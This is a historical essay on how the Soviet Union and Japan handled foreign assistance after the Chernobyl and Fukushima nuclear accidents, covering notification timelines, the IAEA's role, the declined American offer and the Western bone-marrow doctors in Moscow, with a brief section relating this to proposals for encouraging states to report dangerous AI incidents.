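# Why the Soviet Union and Japan accepted foreign help after Chernobyl and Fukushima, and what this suggests about states leading in AI

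## Two nuclear accidents and the question of foreign help

The two worst nuclear power accidents happened in countries with large nuclear industries. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and a tsunami cut the electricity at Fukushima Daiichi, a Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) station on Japan's Pacific coast. Three of its reactors melted down over the next few days.

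The Soviet Union had designed and built the type of reactor that failed at Chernobyl, and its army had chemical troops for work on contaminated ground. Japan had more than fifty reactors, a nuclear regulator, research institutes and well-equipped armed forces. Yet both states accepted some foreign help. The Soviet leadership let Western doctors into a Moscow hospital but declined aid from Western governments. Japan worked with American nuclear specialists and a very large American military force, but made slower or narrower use of other offers. Both governments also dealt with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, on terms they had a large say in. This section asks why capable states accept help from some foreigners and not others. The answer depends a good deal on what each accident was like and who knew about it when.

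### Chernobyl, April 1986

Chernobyl's Unit 4 was an RBMK, a Soviet reactor type in which graphite slows the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going, and water carries off the heat through pressure tubes. Fifteen RBMKs were in service. The design was dangerous at low power because when more of the water boiled into steam, the reaction sped up, which made more steam.

The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), which rests mainly on what Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that August, traces the accident to a test during a planned shutdown. The staff wanted to know whether a turbine could go on supplying electricity during a blackout for the short time the diesel generators needed to start. They ended up running the reactor at 200 megawatts of heat, although operating procedures restricted running below 700, with most of the control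 rods out and some safety systems switched off. Steam built up and the power began to climb. With so few rods in the core, the operators could not stop it quickly. By the Soviet experts' calculation the first peak reached a hundred times normal full power within four seconds. Fuel burst into fragments, a steam explosion shifted the 1,000-tonne plate above the core, and a second explosion threw hot pieces of the reactor out of the building. (The report laid heavy blame on the operators. The same advisory group moved much of that blame to the reactor's design in 1992.)

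Air then reached the hot graphite, which burned. Crews dropped some 5,000 tonnes of boron, dolomite, sand, clay and lead on the wrecked reactor. The release of radioactive material fell for a few days, but the covering also trapped heat. By about the ninth day, the daily release had risen to roughly four times its level on the fifth. It dropped sharply only after 5 May. The IAEA's experts counted 31 dead among plant staff and response teams, and 203 people with acute radiation sickness.

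The authorities began to evacuate the day after the explosion, starting with some 50,000 residents of Pripyat, the town where the plant's workers lived. A week later they widened the evacuation zone to 30 km. The exact number of evacuees is uncertain. The IAEA's experts gave a total of 135,000, while Forced Migration Review's *Nuclear disasters and displacement* gives 116,000 by the end of 1986.

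The outside world learned of all this as follows:

- 26 April, 01:23: Unit 4 explodes. Firefighters put out the last of the building fires at about 05:00.
- 26 April, later: the first official report to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, describes a core that is cooling down and a town with no need to evacuate.
- 27 April: buses take the people of Pripyat away.
- 28 April, morning: radiation alarms go off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear power station.
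- 28 April, about 10:00: reports of raised radiation reach Sweden's radiation protection authority, which has a task force in session half an hour later.
- 28 April, later: the Soviet news agency TASS announces an accident at Chernobyl.

At Sweden's Forsmark nuclear power station, the radioactivity seemed to come from the shoes of workers arriving for their shift, according to *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident*, an account by Sweden's geological survey (SGU). The station first suspected a leak of its own and sent non-essential staff away. But radiation levels soon turned out to be up along Sweden's whole eastern coast, as Jensen and Lindhe describe in *Monitoring the fallout*. The times in the list come from the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986).

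Swedish experts then worked backwards through three days of wind data and concluded that the source was in the Soviet Union. When the matter came up in Moscow, the reply was that Soviet nuclear officials knew nothing of any incident, according to RFE/RL's *Chernobyl a radioactive emergency alarm has come from Denmark*.

TASS announced in a few lines that a reactor had been damaged, a government commission was at work, and "aid is being given to those affected" (UPI, 1986). The text UPI quoted did not date the accident or mention radiation. According to UPI, this was the first time the Soviet Union had acknowledged a nuclear accident.

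More than two days had passed since the explosion. The delay was partly due to Soviet leaders being poorly informed. The National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), a collection of Soviet documents, includes that first misleading report to the Politburo from the Ministry of Energy. But ignorance does not fully explain the delay, because by 27 April Moscow knew enough to evacuate a town and still told no one abroad.

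### Fukushima Daiichi, March 2011

At Fukushima, the three operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, stopping the chain reaction as designed. But nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so pumps have to keep water moving past it, and most of those pumps need electricity. The earthquake had cut the lines from the grid. The tsunami, 14 to 15 metres high at the site, then knocked out every emergency diesel generator except one at Unit 6.

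Some cooling equipment could run without mains power, but how long it kept the fuel cool varied widely between reactors. According to the analysis that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2011) published that June, the fuel in Unit 1 was out of the water and starting to melt by the first evening. The fuel stayed underwater until the morning of 13 March in Unit 3 and the evening of 14 March in Unit 2. In all three reactors, the fuel's metal cladding reacted with steam and produced hydrogen. Hydrogen explosions wrecked the reactor buildings of Unit 1 on 12 March and Unit 3 on 14 March. On 15 March there was an explosion at Unit 4, which had no fuel in its reactor, and the sound of another was heard at Unit 2.

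The government ordered people within 3 km to leave on the first night, extended the order to 20 km the next evening, and on 15 March told those between 20 and 30 km to stay indoors. In April it added contaminated areas further out to the evacuation. *The Accident at TEPCO's Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations* (2011), by Japan's Nuclear Emergency Response Headquarters, puts the population of the 20 km zone at about 78,000 and that of the areas added in April at 10,000. *Responding to the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2026), by Aoki, the US Department of Energy official who managed data from the department's team in Japan, gives a total of 160,000 evacuees.

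The Japanese timeline covers a single afternoon and evening, 11 March, in local time:

- 14:46: the earthquake strikes.
- 15:37 to 15:41: Units 1, 2 and 3 lose all mains-type (alternating current) power. TEPCO tells the government at 15:42.
- 16:21: the IAEA's duty officer makes contact with Japan's nuclear regulator.
- 16:45: TEPCO reports that it can no longer inject emergency cooling water at Units 1 and 2. The government dates its first report to the IAEA to the same minute.
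- 16:48: the IAEA sends Japan an offer of assistance.
- 18:45: a message from the regulator that names Fukushima Daiichi reaches the IAEA.
- 19:03: the prime minister declares a nuclear emergency.

Japan gave notice on the day of the earthquake, though the two official accounts differ about the hour. According to the IAEA's log (IAEA, 2011), the agency's duty officer made the first contact, and the first message recorded from the Japanese regulator, at 17:45, mentioned only Onagawa, another plant on the same coast. Japan's claim that it reported at 16:45 is consistent with the log, since the two sides were already in contact by then, but specific notice about Fukushima came two hours after the claimed report. That was four hours after the earthquake, still fast compared with Chernobyl, where the Soviet Union took days to give notice and did so only after Swedish instruments had detected the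 radiation.

Japan reported the start of the accident promptly but did less well later on. When TEPCO released low-level radioactive water into the sea on 4 April, neighbouring countries got poor warning, and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the notification "not satisfactory" in its own report.

Both emergencies also unfolded slowly enough for foreign help to matter, if the affected state wanted it. Chernobyl released large amounts of radioactive material for more than a week. At Fukushima, all three meltdowns began after the IAEA had made its first offer. Unit 1's began that same evening, Unit 3's on 13 March and Unit 2's on 14 March.

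### The IAEA, and the steps from an offer to help

The IAEA promotes cooperation between states on nuclear energy, writes safety standards, and inspects nuclear material to check that states do not divert it to weapons. It has no emergency crews of its own and cannot send people into a country without its consent. The plant's operator and the state where the plant is located remain responsible for an accident. The agency passes official information between governments, informs the public, and arranges foreign assistance if the affected state asks. Many of these arrangements date from two 1986 conventions, one on notification and one on assistance, which states drew up because of Chernobyl.

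Offering, requesting and accepting help are separate events, though people often conflate them. A foreign party makes an offer, the affected state makes a request, and that state accepts when it actually lets the people or equipment in. The first week at Fukushima included all three. The IAEA offered its services on 11 March, when its Director General, Yukiya Amano, spoke of "technical assistance of any kind" (IAEA, *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log*, 2011). It offered again on 12 March. On 15 March Japan made a much narrower request, for experts in environmental monitoring and in the effects of radiation on health. On 16 March the agency passed on a Japanese request to the United States and France for robots and remotely controlled vehicles that could work in high radiation. The first IAEA monitoring team started work on 18 March.

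In those requests, Japan asked its helpers to measure radiation and supply machines, but did not ask the IAEA for advice on the reactors. The reason may have been pride, sound judgement about what was scarce, or the fact that Japan was discussing the reactors with other foreigners. We can't tell which from the dates alone.

Many offers of help had no clear result. The IAEA received official offers for Japan from 22 states and the European Commission. Japan's June report lists experts from the United States, France, Russia, South Korea, China and the United Kingdom as having come and given advice. The United Kingdom is not on the IAEA's list, so some help evidently came through other channels, and the number of offers is a poor guide to what help a country accepted. Japan also accepted help without ever invoking the convention on assistance, the treaty written for this purpose.

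Notification is another separate act, in which a state tells other governments or an international body that an accident has happened. A state can notify without wanting help, or accept help for an accident it tried to keep quiet. The Soviet Union came close to the second case. It first publicly admitted the accident after the Swedish alarm, and any help it took came later. Japan notified first and requested IAEA help four days later. By Japan's account, it sent its first report three minutes before the IAEA's first offer arrived. If so, the offer cannot have prompted the report.

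### Why the accidents come up in discussions of AI

Some people concerned with the governance of artificial intelligence propose a bargain with frontier AI states, meaning those that host developers of the most capable systems (at present above all the United States and China). If such a state suffered a dangerous incident, its government might keep quiet for fear of embarrassment or of losing ground to a rival. An advance promise of technical assistance or compute (the specialised computing capacity used to train and run AI systems) might give it a reason to report early. The Soviet Union and Japan accepted foreign help after Chernobyl and Fukushima, which answers the objection that a proud and capable state would refuse on principle. But the bargain also requires the prospect of help to change what a government does while the incident is still secret. In April 1986 no foreign government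 could offer aid for an accident it had not heard of, and the direct evidence from both accidents concerns how states behave once others know.

### Six episodes

Most of the evidence comes from six episodes. The three Soviet ones are the dealings with foreign governments and firms in the first weeks, the work of Western doctors at Moscow's Hospital No. 6, and the cooperation with the IAEA between May and August 1986. The three Japanese ones are the American military relief operation, the work of American nuclear specialists in Tokyo, and the IAEA's missions to Japan from 2011 on.

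Help in these episodes was seldom purely a gift. After Chernobyl, the leaders of seven industrialised countries issued a statement that offered the Soviet Union aid and also asked for information about the cause. A government weighing such an offer has to consider what the helpers will see as well as what they will bring. The same questions therefore apply to all six episodes: who the foreigners were and what they offered, what the affected state accepted and refused, who kept control of the work, what the helpers learned that they could not have learned from outside, and whether the help achieved anything.

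## The Soviet Union's first weeks: government offers declined, advice and equipment sought

On 28 April 1986, more than two days after the explosion, the Politburo of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union (CPSU) held an extraordinary session on Chernobyl. A working record of the session (CPSU Politburo, 1986) shows that the leaders were short of ideas. Vladimir Dolgikh opened by reporting that Unit 4 was lost and that they would have to bury it. Helicopter crews had dropped sixty sacks on the reactor and needed to drop 1,800. Prime Minister Nikolai Ryzhkov put the temperature inside at about 900 degrees. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, asked whether there weren't planned measures for such a case, and later asked Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, what should be done. Akhromeyev replied that, realistically, they could only go on dropping sand and boron.

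Foreign countries came up briefly. Gorbachev wanted a public statement quickly, and several colleagues agreed. Anatoly Dobrynin, who had been ambassador in Washington for more than twenty years, added that the Americans would notice the explosion and the radioactive cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, asked whether "our friends" should get special information, since they bought Soviet equipment for their nuclear power stations. Gorbachev answered that the Soviet public came first. Towards the end, Dobrynin suggested taking account of American experience in cleaning up after nuclear power station accidents, probably meaning the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

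Nobody in the record takes up that suggestion, proposes asking a foreign government for help, or discusses what to do if one offered it. The session ended with decisions on the clean-up, the evacuees, a press announcement and an investigation. A working record can leave things out, but the minutes of the next day's meeting, the CPSU Politburo's *Protocol #1* (1986), do not mention foreign help either. At that meeting, the operational group handling the accident for the Politburo approved messages to the leaders of several capitalist and socialist countries about the accident and the measures taken.

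Dobrynin's first remark matters because he gave foreign detection as a reason to speak. Nobody in the record mentions Sweden, where alarms had gone off that morning, so he seems to have been predicting that foreigners would find out. He had good grounds, because Ryzhkov had just told the meeting that the cloud had reached Vilnius, in Soviet Lithuania, the day before. Ryzhkov's report also makes a later Soviet explanation hard to believe. The Los Angeles Times' *UCLA Doctor Operating on A-Plant Victims* reported that Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet specialist on the United States, told the BBC a few days later that the Kremlin had not informed neighbouring countries because it felt sure the contamination would stay inside the Soviet Union.

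### Asking how to put out a graphite fire

On 29 April, Soviet diplomats sought advice in West Germany and Sweden. At 8:10 that morning, according to Time, a scientific liaison officer from the Soviet embassy in Bonn arrived without an appointment at the Atomforum, West Germany's nuclear power industry association. He asked Peter Haug, who worked there, whether the Germans knew anyone who could advise on putting out a graphite fire. The Soviet embassy in Stockholm asked the Swedish nuclear inspectorate a similar question.

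The operational group's minutes for 29 April contain no instruction to the embassies, so the order may have come from a lower level. In Bonn the officer also avoided the government by approaching the Atomforum, a private body. Asking its staff a question was very different from one state asking another for aid. The inspectorate in Stockholm was a state agency, but the embassy asked it only for technical advice, not people or equipment.

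But to get useful advice, the diplomats had to say what was burning. In an RBMK, graphite surrounds the fuel in the core, so burning graphite means that air has got into the reactor. An official of the inspectorate in Stockholm realised this at once and told Swedish radio that the graphite was probably on fire and that it "burns like coal", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Thousands Flee Soviet Disaster*. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Advice on nuclear fire sought*, German experts thought that if the graphite had caught fire, the core had almost certainly melted and released enormous amounts of radiation. By asking for advice, the diplomats also revealed that the fire was still burning on the fourth day and that the Soviet side wasn't sure how to stop it.

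Soviet officials were admitting none of this in public. In a statement read on Soviet television on the evening of 29 April, the government said that the accident had destroyed part of the reactor building's structure and killed two people, and that radiation levels had "stabilized". By then the rest of the world had heard about the graphite. The BBC had reported the Stockholm request at 11:00 GMT and the Bonn request two hours later, less than seven hours after the officer walked into the Atomforum. These times come from American diplomats' cables in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Accident* (1986), from the files of Jack Matlock, President Reagan's adviser on the Soviet Union.

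According to the same cables, the Soviet embassy in Stockholm was asking the Swedes for help with the fire while Moscow left their questions about the accident unanswered. The Swedish ambassador there had submitted a long list of technical questions and received no answers. The embassy officer who approached the inspectorate couldn't give any details either, so the Swedes had to advise on the fire knowing almost nothing about it.

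Western governments had evidence of the damage besides the Soviet requests. Swedish scientists had already found airborne particles exposed to temperatures so high that only serious damage to a reactor core could explain them. The Americans had pictures, as Secretary of State George Shultz hinted on television. On 30 April the White House publicly described a graphite fire that had destroyed most of the core, in a statement reproduced by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media. American intelligence might well have reached that conclusion without help from Soviet diplomats. The requests added confirmation from the Soviet side, in a form that journalists could understand and print the same day.

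The embassies asked for advice only after TASS had announced the accident. Asking was much less damaging by 29 April, when it revealed only how bad the accident was, than it would have been on 26 or 27 April, when it would have revealed that there had been an accident at all.

Outsiders also filled gaps in the official account with false information. Foreign reporters in Moscow repeated a Kiev woman's claim that some 2,000 people had died on the way to hospital. IAEA experts later counted 31 deaths. A government that releases one alarming fact and withholds the rest can look worse than if it had given a full account, although the Soviet leaders may not have seen it that way in April 1986.

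The advice was probably of little use. The Swedes admitted that they knew little about graphite reactors. They recommended cooling the reactor with water and enclosing the core, and suggested asking the British, who had fought a graphite fire at their Windscale reactor in 1957. The Atomforum began looking for German specialists, but its spokesman wasn't sure whether Moscow wanted them to travel or only to answer questions. Soviet crews were already dropping sand and boron before either embassy asked, and Dolgikh had already told the Politburo that the reactor would have to be buried. IAEA officials who visited in May reported that the firefighters could use neither water nor chemicals (their account is in another folder of the Reagan Library files).

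### The American offer

The United States made its offer on the same day, 29 April. Rozanne Ridgway, an assistant secretary of state, was to give it to Oleg Sokolov, the diplomat in charge of the Soviet embassy in Washington, as a message from Reagan to Gorbachev. The text in the Reagan Library files is quite specific. The United States could immediately send a party of scientists from its Nuclear Emergency Search Team to work out what was needed, and could follow up with:

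- forecasts of where the wind would carry the radioactive material;
- a helicopter-borne system for mapping the contamination on the ground;
- teams with instruments for measuring radioactivity in water, air and soil;
- medical staff with experience of diagnosing and treating radiation exposure;
- experts in decontamination and in recovering from a reactor accident.

The State Department told its embassy in Moscow to say, separately from the president's message, that the United States was concerned about the radiation and would appreciate more details. Somebody in Washington evidently saw that the offer would look better without a request for information attached, but the department's press announcement that day combined the two.

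Sokolov brought the reply on the afternoon of 30 April, in two short notes now in the Reagan Library. In the first, the Soviet government said it had enough material, scientific and technical resources to deal with the consequences and did not need help from other states for the moment. The second thanked Reagan for his sympathy and repeated the point. State Department officials noticed that the first note looked like a circular to all Soviet embassies. If they were right, Moscow was declining help from governments in general, not just from the Americans. *Physicians' reaction to Chernobyl explosion*, a medical journal article from the time, likewise reports that the Soviets at first refused technical help from many countries.

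American officials described the Soviet reply to their offer of help differently. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Marrow-Donor Network Offers to Assist Victims*, the State Department's position was that Moscow had turned down both doctors and technical expertise. Shultz told NBC that he "wouldn't call it a refusal", since the Soviets had expressed thanks and said they had the materials and expertise themselves. Either way, the Soviet Union had not accepted the offer, although the words "at the present moment" left room for a change of mind.

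The claim to have sufficient resources was partly true. Ryzhkov had told the Politburo that 1,500 tons of lead had been found, of which 150 had arrived. According to the CPSU Politburo's *Protocol #2* (1986), the minutes for 30 April, 600 people were already decontaminating the site, and a brigade of 2,000 chemical troops with 650 pieces of equipment would start work on 4 May. But according to the previous day's minutes, the operational group found "serious weaknesses" in the medical care of evacuees and criticised the civil defence forces for having no clear programme of action. It also ordered the head of the state weather service to fly to the area and compile clear and reliable information on radiation levels for each district.

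This last order shows that on 29 April the Soviet leadership wanted reliable radiation figures, and much of the American offer was help with mapping and measuring radiation. But American teams would then have had the figures too. When Sokolov delivered the notes, Mark Palmer of the State Department asked him about the radiation level at the site, the danger to Kiev and its water supply, and where the radiation was moving. Sokolov promised only that Moscow would provide more information as it became available. If Moscow had accepted the helicopter, the Americans would have learned most of what Palmer asked, whether or not Moscow chose to tell them.

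That may be why the Soviet government declined, but this reason does not appear in the notes or the minutes, and the minutes of 29 and 30 April contain no discussion of the offer. Another possible reason is that the leaders thought their own people could do the job.

### American motives and Soviet suspicion

In a draft statement in the Reagan Library, the White House attributed the offer to the president's concern for the safety and welfare of everyone affected. The speed and detail of the offer make that believable. American officials also needed information for practical reasons. In guidance for its spokesman on 1 May, the State Department said it wanted more details to help protect Americans in the region and to judge what the accident meant for the safety of Western reactors.

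By 2 May the State Department was also using the accident to make a general case against Gorbachev. In a secret cable to Shultz, it called the coming summit of seven industrialised countries in Tokyo a "timely opportunity" for a firm but moderate allied response. It wanted the allies to press for an international agreement on reporting nuclear accidents and for formal arrangements on emergency assistance. It also wanted them to conclude that Gorbachev's new openness might be only a matter of style, and to look harder at Soviet conduct on issues from arms control to human rights.

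Foreigners who understood the accident might also make demands. Reports were already circulating that the West Germans were urging Moscow to shut down its other Chernobyl-type reactors. In a situation report in the same Reagan Library folder, the CIA estimated that closing all fifteen would remove 15,500 megawatts of Soviet generating capacity. The agency expected Moscow to accept this only for a very strong reason, such as a basic design fault. Gromyko's worry about foreign customers suggests a related risk, that a close look at Unit 4 could damage confidence in Soviet nuclear technology well beyond Chernobyl.

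In a commentary reported on 4 May, the Soviet news agency TASS accused the United States and Britain of exploiting the accident for "sordid political aims" and trying to distract the world from the American bombing of Libya on 15 April. Shultz denied this, telling ABC that "we haven't been trying to beat them over the head". Gorbachev made a similar accusation against the Tokyo summit in a mid-May speech. The White House called the charge unfounded and added "Our offer stands", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials View Speech as Propaganda*.

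The TASS accusations and the cable about Tokyo both came after the refusal, so they don't establish that distrust of American motives decided the matter on 30 April. Relations were already poor by then, since the Libya raid had taken place only two weeks earlier and Moscow had postponed a meeting between the two foreign ministers. But the first Soviet note used apparently standard wording, which would have been the same in a reply to a friendlier government.

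On 4 May the Soviet government took a more flexible position in a statement carried by TASS. It acknowledged offers from other states, private companies and individual citizens, and said it could manage most of the emergency work with its own resources, but would gratefully accept help "offered with good intentions" where it could be useful. As examples, it named Robert Gale, an American doctor who was already in Moscow, and the head of the IAEA, who was about to arrive.

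Moscow could decide who met the condition about good intentions. Neither of its examples came from a foreign government. Gale had come through a private offer, and his hosts knew him as a doctor with a particular skill. The United States, which had offered its own doctors five days earlier, made no further progress. On 8 May its diplomats repeated the offer at the Soviet Foreign Ministry, arguing that more openness would help the Soviet Union's image abroad. According to their cable in the Reagan Library, the Soviet official largely agreed and promised to pass on their latest request for information.

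### Buying equipment

Moscow could also buy what it needed. Companies selling equipment don't usually expect public thanks, and they don't criticise their customers at summits as governments can. The CIA's *Soviet Efforts to Purchase Radiation Decontamination Equipment* (1986), an information report released in March 2025, describes one such attempt. The agency had marked the report "not finally evaluated", meaning that it was passing on information whose accuracy it had not yet judged.

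On 12 May, according to the report, a Soviet deputy minister of public health, Oleg Osipov, met representatives of Helling, a Hamburg trading firm that had sold scientific and technical equipment to the Soviet Union for fifteen years. They had scheduled the meeting some time before, but the topic changed at the last minute. Osipov asked the firm to propose, as soon as possible, portable and large stationary decontamination systems for use around Chernobyl. He was also interested in dialysis machines for patients with radiation injuries. He showed less interest in sensitive radiation meters, so a lack of meters may no longer have been the main problem. He did not specify quantities or a budget.

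The people at the meeting understood that Osipov was asking because the Soviet Union didn't have enough equipment. This fits poorly with the note of 30 April, although the work had also changed since then, from smothering a fire to cleaning up a large area. Buying equipment, like asking for advice, meant revealing information about the accident. Osipov implied that the reactor had at least partly melted, and described four tunnels that workers were digging beneath it to put in concrete. His host, an official of the State Committee for Science and Technology, added that the reactor had been running at seven percent of its power when it exploded. The IAEA had published the same figure three days earlier, which makes the CIA's account a little more credible but also means that the salesmen learned less than they may have thought.

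The report is dated 14 May, so American intelligence had an account of Soviet shortages within two days of a private commercial meeting in Moscow. Trying to buy equipment spared the Soviet government a public request, but it did not keep the need secret. A purchase would also use up foreign currency at a bad time. The official from the State Committee complained that oil prices and the dollar were both falling, just when contamination in Ukraine would force the country to buy more grain from the West. The report ends before any sale, and it is unknown whether Helling delivered anything.

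A better-known story about foreign equipment is unconfirmed. In the 2019 television series *Chernobyl*, a West German robot breaks down on the roof of the plant almost at once because Soviet officials had given the suppliers a radiation figure far below the real one. If true, it would be a very good example of secrecy ruining help that a state had already decided to accept. But a television drama is poor evidence, and the Soviet and American documents from the first weeks don't support the story. The closest match in them is Akhromeyev's report to the operational group on 30 April that remote-control equipment had reached the plant. The minutes don't record where it came from or whether it worked.

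## Western doctors at Moscow's Hospital No. 6

On 1 May 1986, a day after declining the American government's help, the Soviet Union invited an American doctor, Robert Gale, to Moscow. Gale was a bone marrow specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and chaired the International Bone Marrow Transplant Registry, which tracked transplants around the world and had access to lists of about 75,000 volunteer donors. He landed on 2 May and went straight to Hospital No. 6, which was treating the most badly irradiated Chernobyl patients, and he was operating the next day.

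### The route through Armand Hammer

Gale got there through Armand Hammer, chairman of the oil company Occidental Petroleum. Hammer had first gone to Russia in 1921, during a famine and a typhus epidemic. He came to Lenin's attention there and had known every Soviet leader since. Hammer wrote in the Los Angeles Times' *Let Leaders Start Toward a New Summit* (1986) that he cabled Gorbachev as soon as Gale called him, and that Gale was on his way within 48 hours. Hammer also went to the Soviet embassy in Washington on 29 April to offer the registry's help, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More U.S. Experts, Medical Supplies Flown to Moscow*.

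Moscow had Hammer's offer of Gale's help and the American government's offer at the same time, and accepted only Hammer's. Hammer approached the embassy on the day the United States made its offer, and the Soviets refused that offer the following afternoon. These dates contradict Hammer's explanation that Gale needed a private route because Moscow had already rejected the government's offer.

Gale has since told a different story. In *Chernobyl at 40 years* (Gale 2026), he says the Soviet ambassador in Washington telephoned him at 3 a.m. on 28 April to say that Gorbachev wanted him in Moscow immediately. This would be important if true, because it would mean the Soviet Union asked for foreign help before it publicly admitted the accident. But it is very hard to reconcile with the record from 1986. Gale names the caller as "Anatoly Dubrinin". Anatoly Dobrynin, the former ambassador, was at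 the Politburo session in Moscow that day. His successor, Yuri Dubinin, was still at the United Nations, and papers in the Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron May 1986 (2)* show that the Soviet embassy asked the Americans to approve his appointment only on 12 May. Gale may have merged the two men after forty years. On 30 April 1986, he told the Los Angeles Times that the registry had offered to send experts and that he had no idea how many people might need a transplant, but he did not mention a Soviet request.

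In Moscow, Gale found that nobody had determined the patients' tissue types before the accident. Doctors need this information to find a suitable donor. He sent for two UCLA colleagues, Paul Terasaki, an authority on tissue typing, and Richard Champlin, who ran the university's marrow transplant programme. He also wanted Yair Reisner of Israel's Weizmann Institute, who was visiting a cancer centre in New York. Reisner had developed a way of cleaning donor marrow so that it could come from someone who was not a perfect match.

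The Soviet Union had not had diplomatic relations with Israel since the 1967 war, and Israelis could not normally get visas. Reisner checked with his government, which thought the trip might create some goodwill. He then told Gale that he would not leave the aircraft unless Gale was there to meet him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trip to Aid Chernobyl Victims Transcended Politics, Israeli Says*. When Reisner landed on 6 May with twenty crates of supplies, Gale and the Soviet health minister were waiting. Reisner (2020) recalls in *The Chernobyl Bone-Marrow Transplant Mission* that they went straight past passport control and customs.

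The supplies moved almost as freely. Gale spent much of each day on the telephone to Hammer's assistant in Los Angeles, who found what he asked for and had it shipped. A blood counter came from France, a transplant drug from Switzerland, and technicians from other countries to run the machines. Gale exaggerated slightly when he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Ordinary Americans Also Chip In for Chernobyl Aid* that all of them arrived without visas or customs inspections. When a reporter in Moscow asked him about a Swiss firm that had supposedly struggled to get donated medicines into the country, he conceded that there had been some delays but said everything had eventually arrived, according to an American embassy cable in the Reagan Library files.

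Hammer valued the supplies at more than $600,000 and counted fifteen contributing countries, including the United States. He wrote that the Soviets offered to pay, but he gave them the supplies as a present. The manufacturers were also donors, as they had made the machines available and Hammer had covered the shipping. The offer to pay fits the Soviet approach to Helling, the Hamburg trading firm, in the same two weeks. Early in May, Hammer also said that the Soviets would reimburse him for the doctors' travel.

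### What a marrow transplant could do

Acute radiation syndrome is the illness that follows a large dose of radiation to most or all of the body within a short time. Doctors measure the dose, the energy absorbed by each kilogram of tissue, in gray (Gy) or in an older unit, the rad (1 Gy is 100 rad). Radiation does the most harm to cells that divide often, including the bone marrow cells that make blood. When these die, the body runs short of white cells, which fight infection, and platelets, which stop bleeding. Without supportive care, a dose of 3 to 4 Gy kills about half of those who receive it (Gale and Lazarus, 2023, *Is myelo-ablative pretransplant conditioning really myelo-ablative*).

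Antibiotics and transfusions can keep a patient alive while any surviving marrow recovers. If too little survives, a transplant might supply new blood-forming cells, either permanently or until the patient's own cells recover. But the donor's tissue has to match the patient's closely. A patient whose immune system still works may reject the graft. The graft can also attack the patient's organs, a complication called graft-versus-host disease. Reisner's cleaning method was meant to reduce this danger so that relatives who matched only partly could be donors.

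Transplants also do nothing for burnt skin or a damaged intestine, and many of the Chernobyl patients had both. According to the Soviet report to the IAEA that August, patients with doses high enough to wipe out their immune systems accepted the new marrow but died of burns and intestinal damage, while those with lower doses had a better chance of living anyway and enough immunity left to reject the graft. A transplant could therefore help only patients within a narrow range of doses. Nobody had measured each patient's dose, so the doctors had to estimate it from symptoms and blood tests.

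The visitors knew a great deal about transplants but much less about radiation accidents. By then, doctors worldwide had done about 9,000 marrow transplants, nearly all for leukaemia and other blood diseases and only a handful on accident victims. Few doctors anywhere had seen many victims of radiation accidents. Chernobyl produced almost a third of all the cases of acute radiation sickness ever reported, according to *Health effects in those with acute radiation sickness from the Chernobyl accident* (Mettler, Gus'kova and Gusev, 2007).

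### What the Soviet doctors could already do

The Soviet doctors had been at work for six days before Gale arrived. Michael McCally, one of eight American physicians who visited the hospital on 6 June, described their work in *Hospital Number Six* (McCally, 1986). He reports that the hospital learned of the explosion within two hours and had its first medical team on a plane four hours later. The teams examined between one and two thousand people at the site and sent the first 129 patients to Moscow within a day. By the end of the second day, 299 people were in hospital.

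The teams also worked out how much radiation each patient had received from the damage to their chromosomes, the fall in their white cell count, how soon they had begun to vomit and the severity of their radiation burns. Angelina Guskova, the hospital's director, had studied radiation for more than thirty years. McCally found the care competent and humane, with up-to-date use of antibiotics and blood products from Moscow's five main blood banks. But he was a guest of the Soviets and saw the hospital after a month of foreign deliveries.

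Soviet doctors could also do marrow transplants, and the country had centres equipped for them, although it did not belong to Gale's registry. McCally reports that before Gale came, Soviet doctors had transplanted fetal liver cells into six patients who had no marrow cells left to match with a donor. The liver makes blood before birth, so its cells can in principle replace marrow. All six patients died. In Kyiv, doctors injected donor marrow cells into the bones of nine more patients, whose cases did not appear in the scientific literature until *Hematopoietic cell infusion for the treatment of nuclear disaster victims* (2011).

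But Reisner found that his Soviet colleagues, who had copies of all his papers, lacked the equipment and practical experience to use them. His laboratory was a room with an old sterile hood and the hospital's only centrifuge. His first transplant there took twelve hours instead of the usual ten because he was teaching a young Soviet doctor. By the fourth, on 11 May, she was doing the work under his supervision. Gale said that the Soviet doctors had not previously used the drug combinations that help prevent complications after a transplant. Terasaki left his tissue-typing equipment behind when he went home.

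### Thirteen transplants and two survivors

At a press conference in Moscow on 15 May, Gale said that 19 patients had received bone marrow transplants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gale Says More Chernobyl Victims Will Die of Exposure to Radiation*. The correct figure was 13. Gale and the newspapers had evidently included the six fetal liver patients. McCally attributes those six operations to the Soviet doctors alone, while the Los Angeles Times, after interviewing Gale on his return, reported that Soviet and American doctors had to resort to them together.

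The thirteen had received estimated doses of 5.6 to 13.4 Gy, according to a joint paper by the Soviet and foreign doctors in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1989. Five of them were alive in early July 1986 and four in late August. By November 1988 two were alive, Guskova told a Swedish newspaper, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Marrow Transplants Prove of Little Use to Chernobyl Victims*. On the flight home, Gale had told McCally that he and his Soviet colleagues expected about a quarter of the patients, or about three, to survive.

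Both survivors were among the four patients who had no matching donor and received Reisner's cleaned marrow. That is a striking result for his method, but with so few patients it could easily be chance, and Reisner says it is very difficult to draw conclusions from it.

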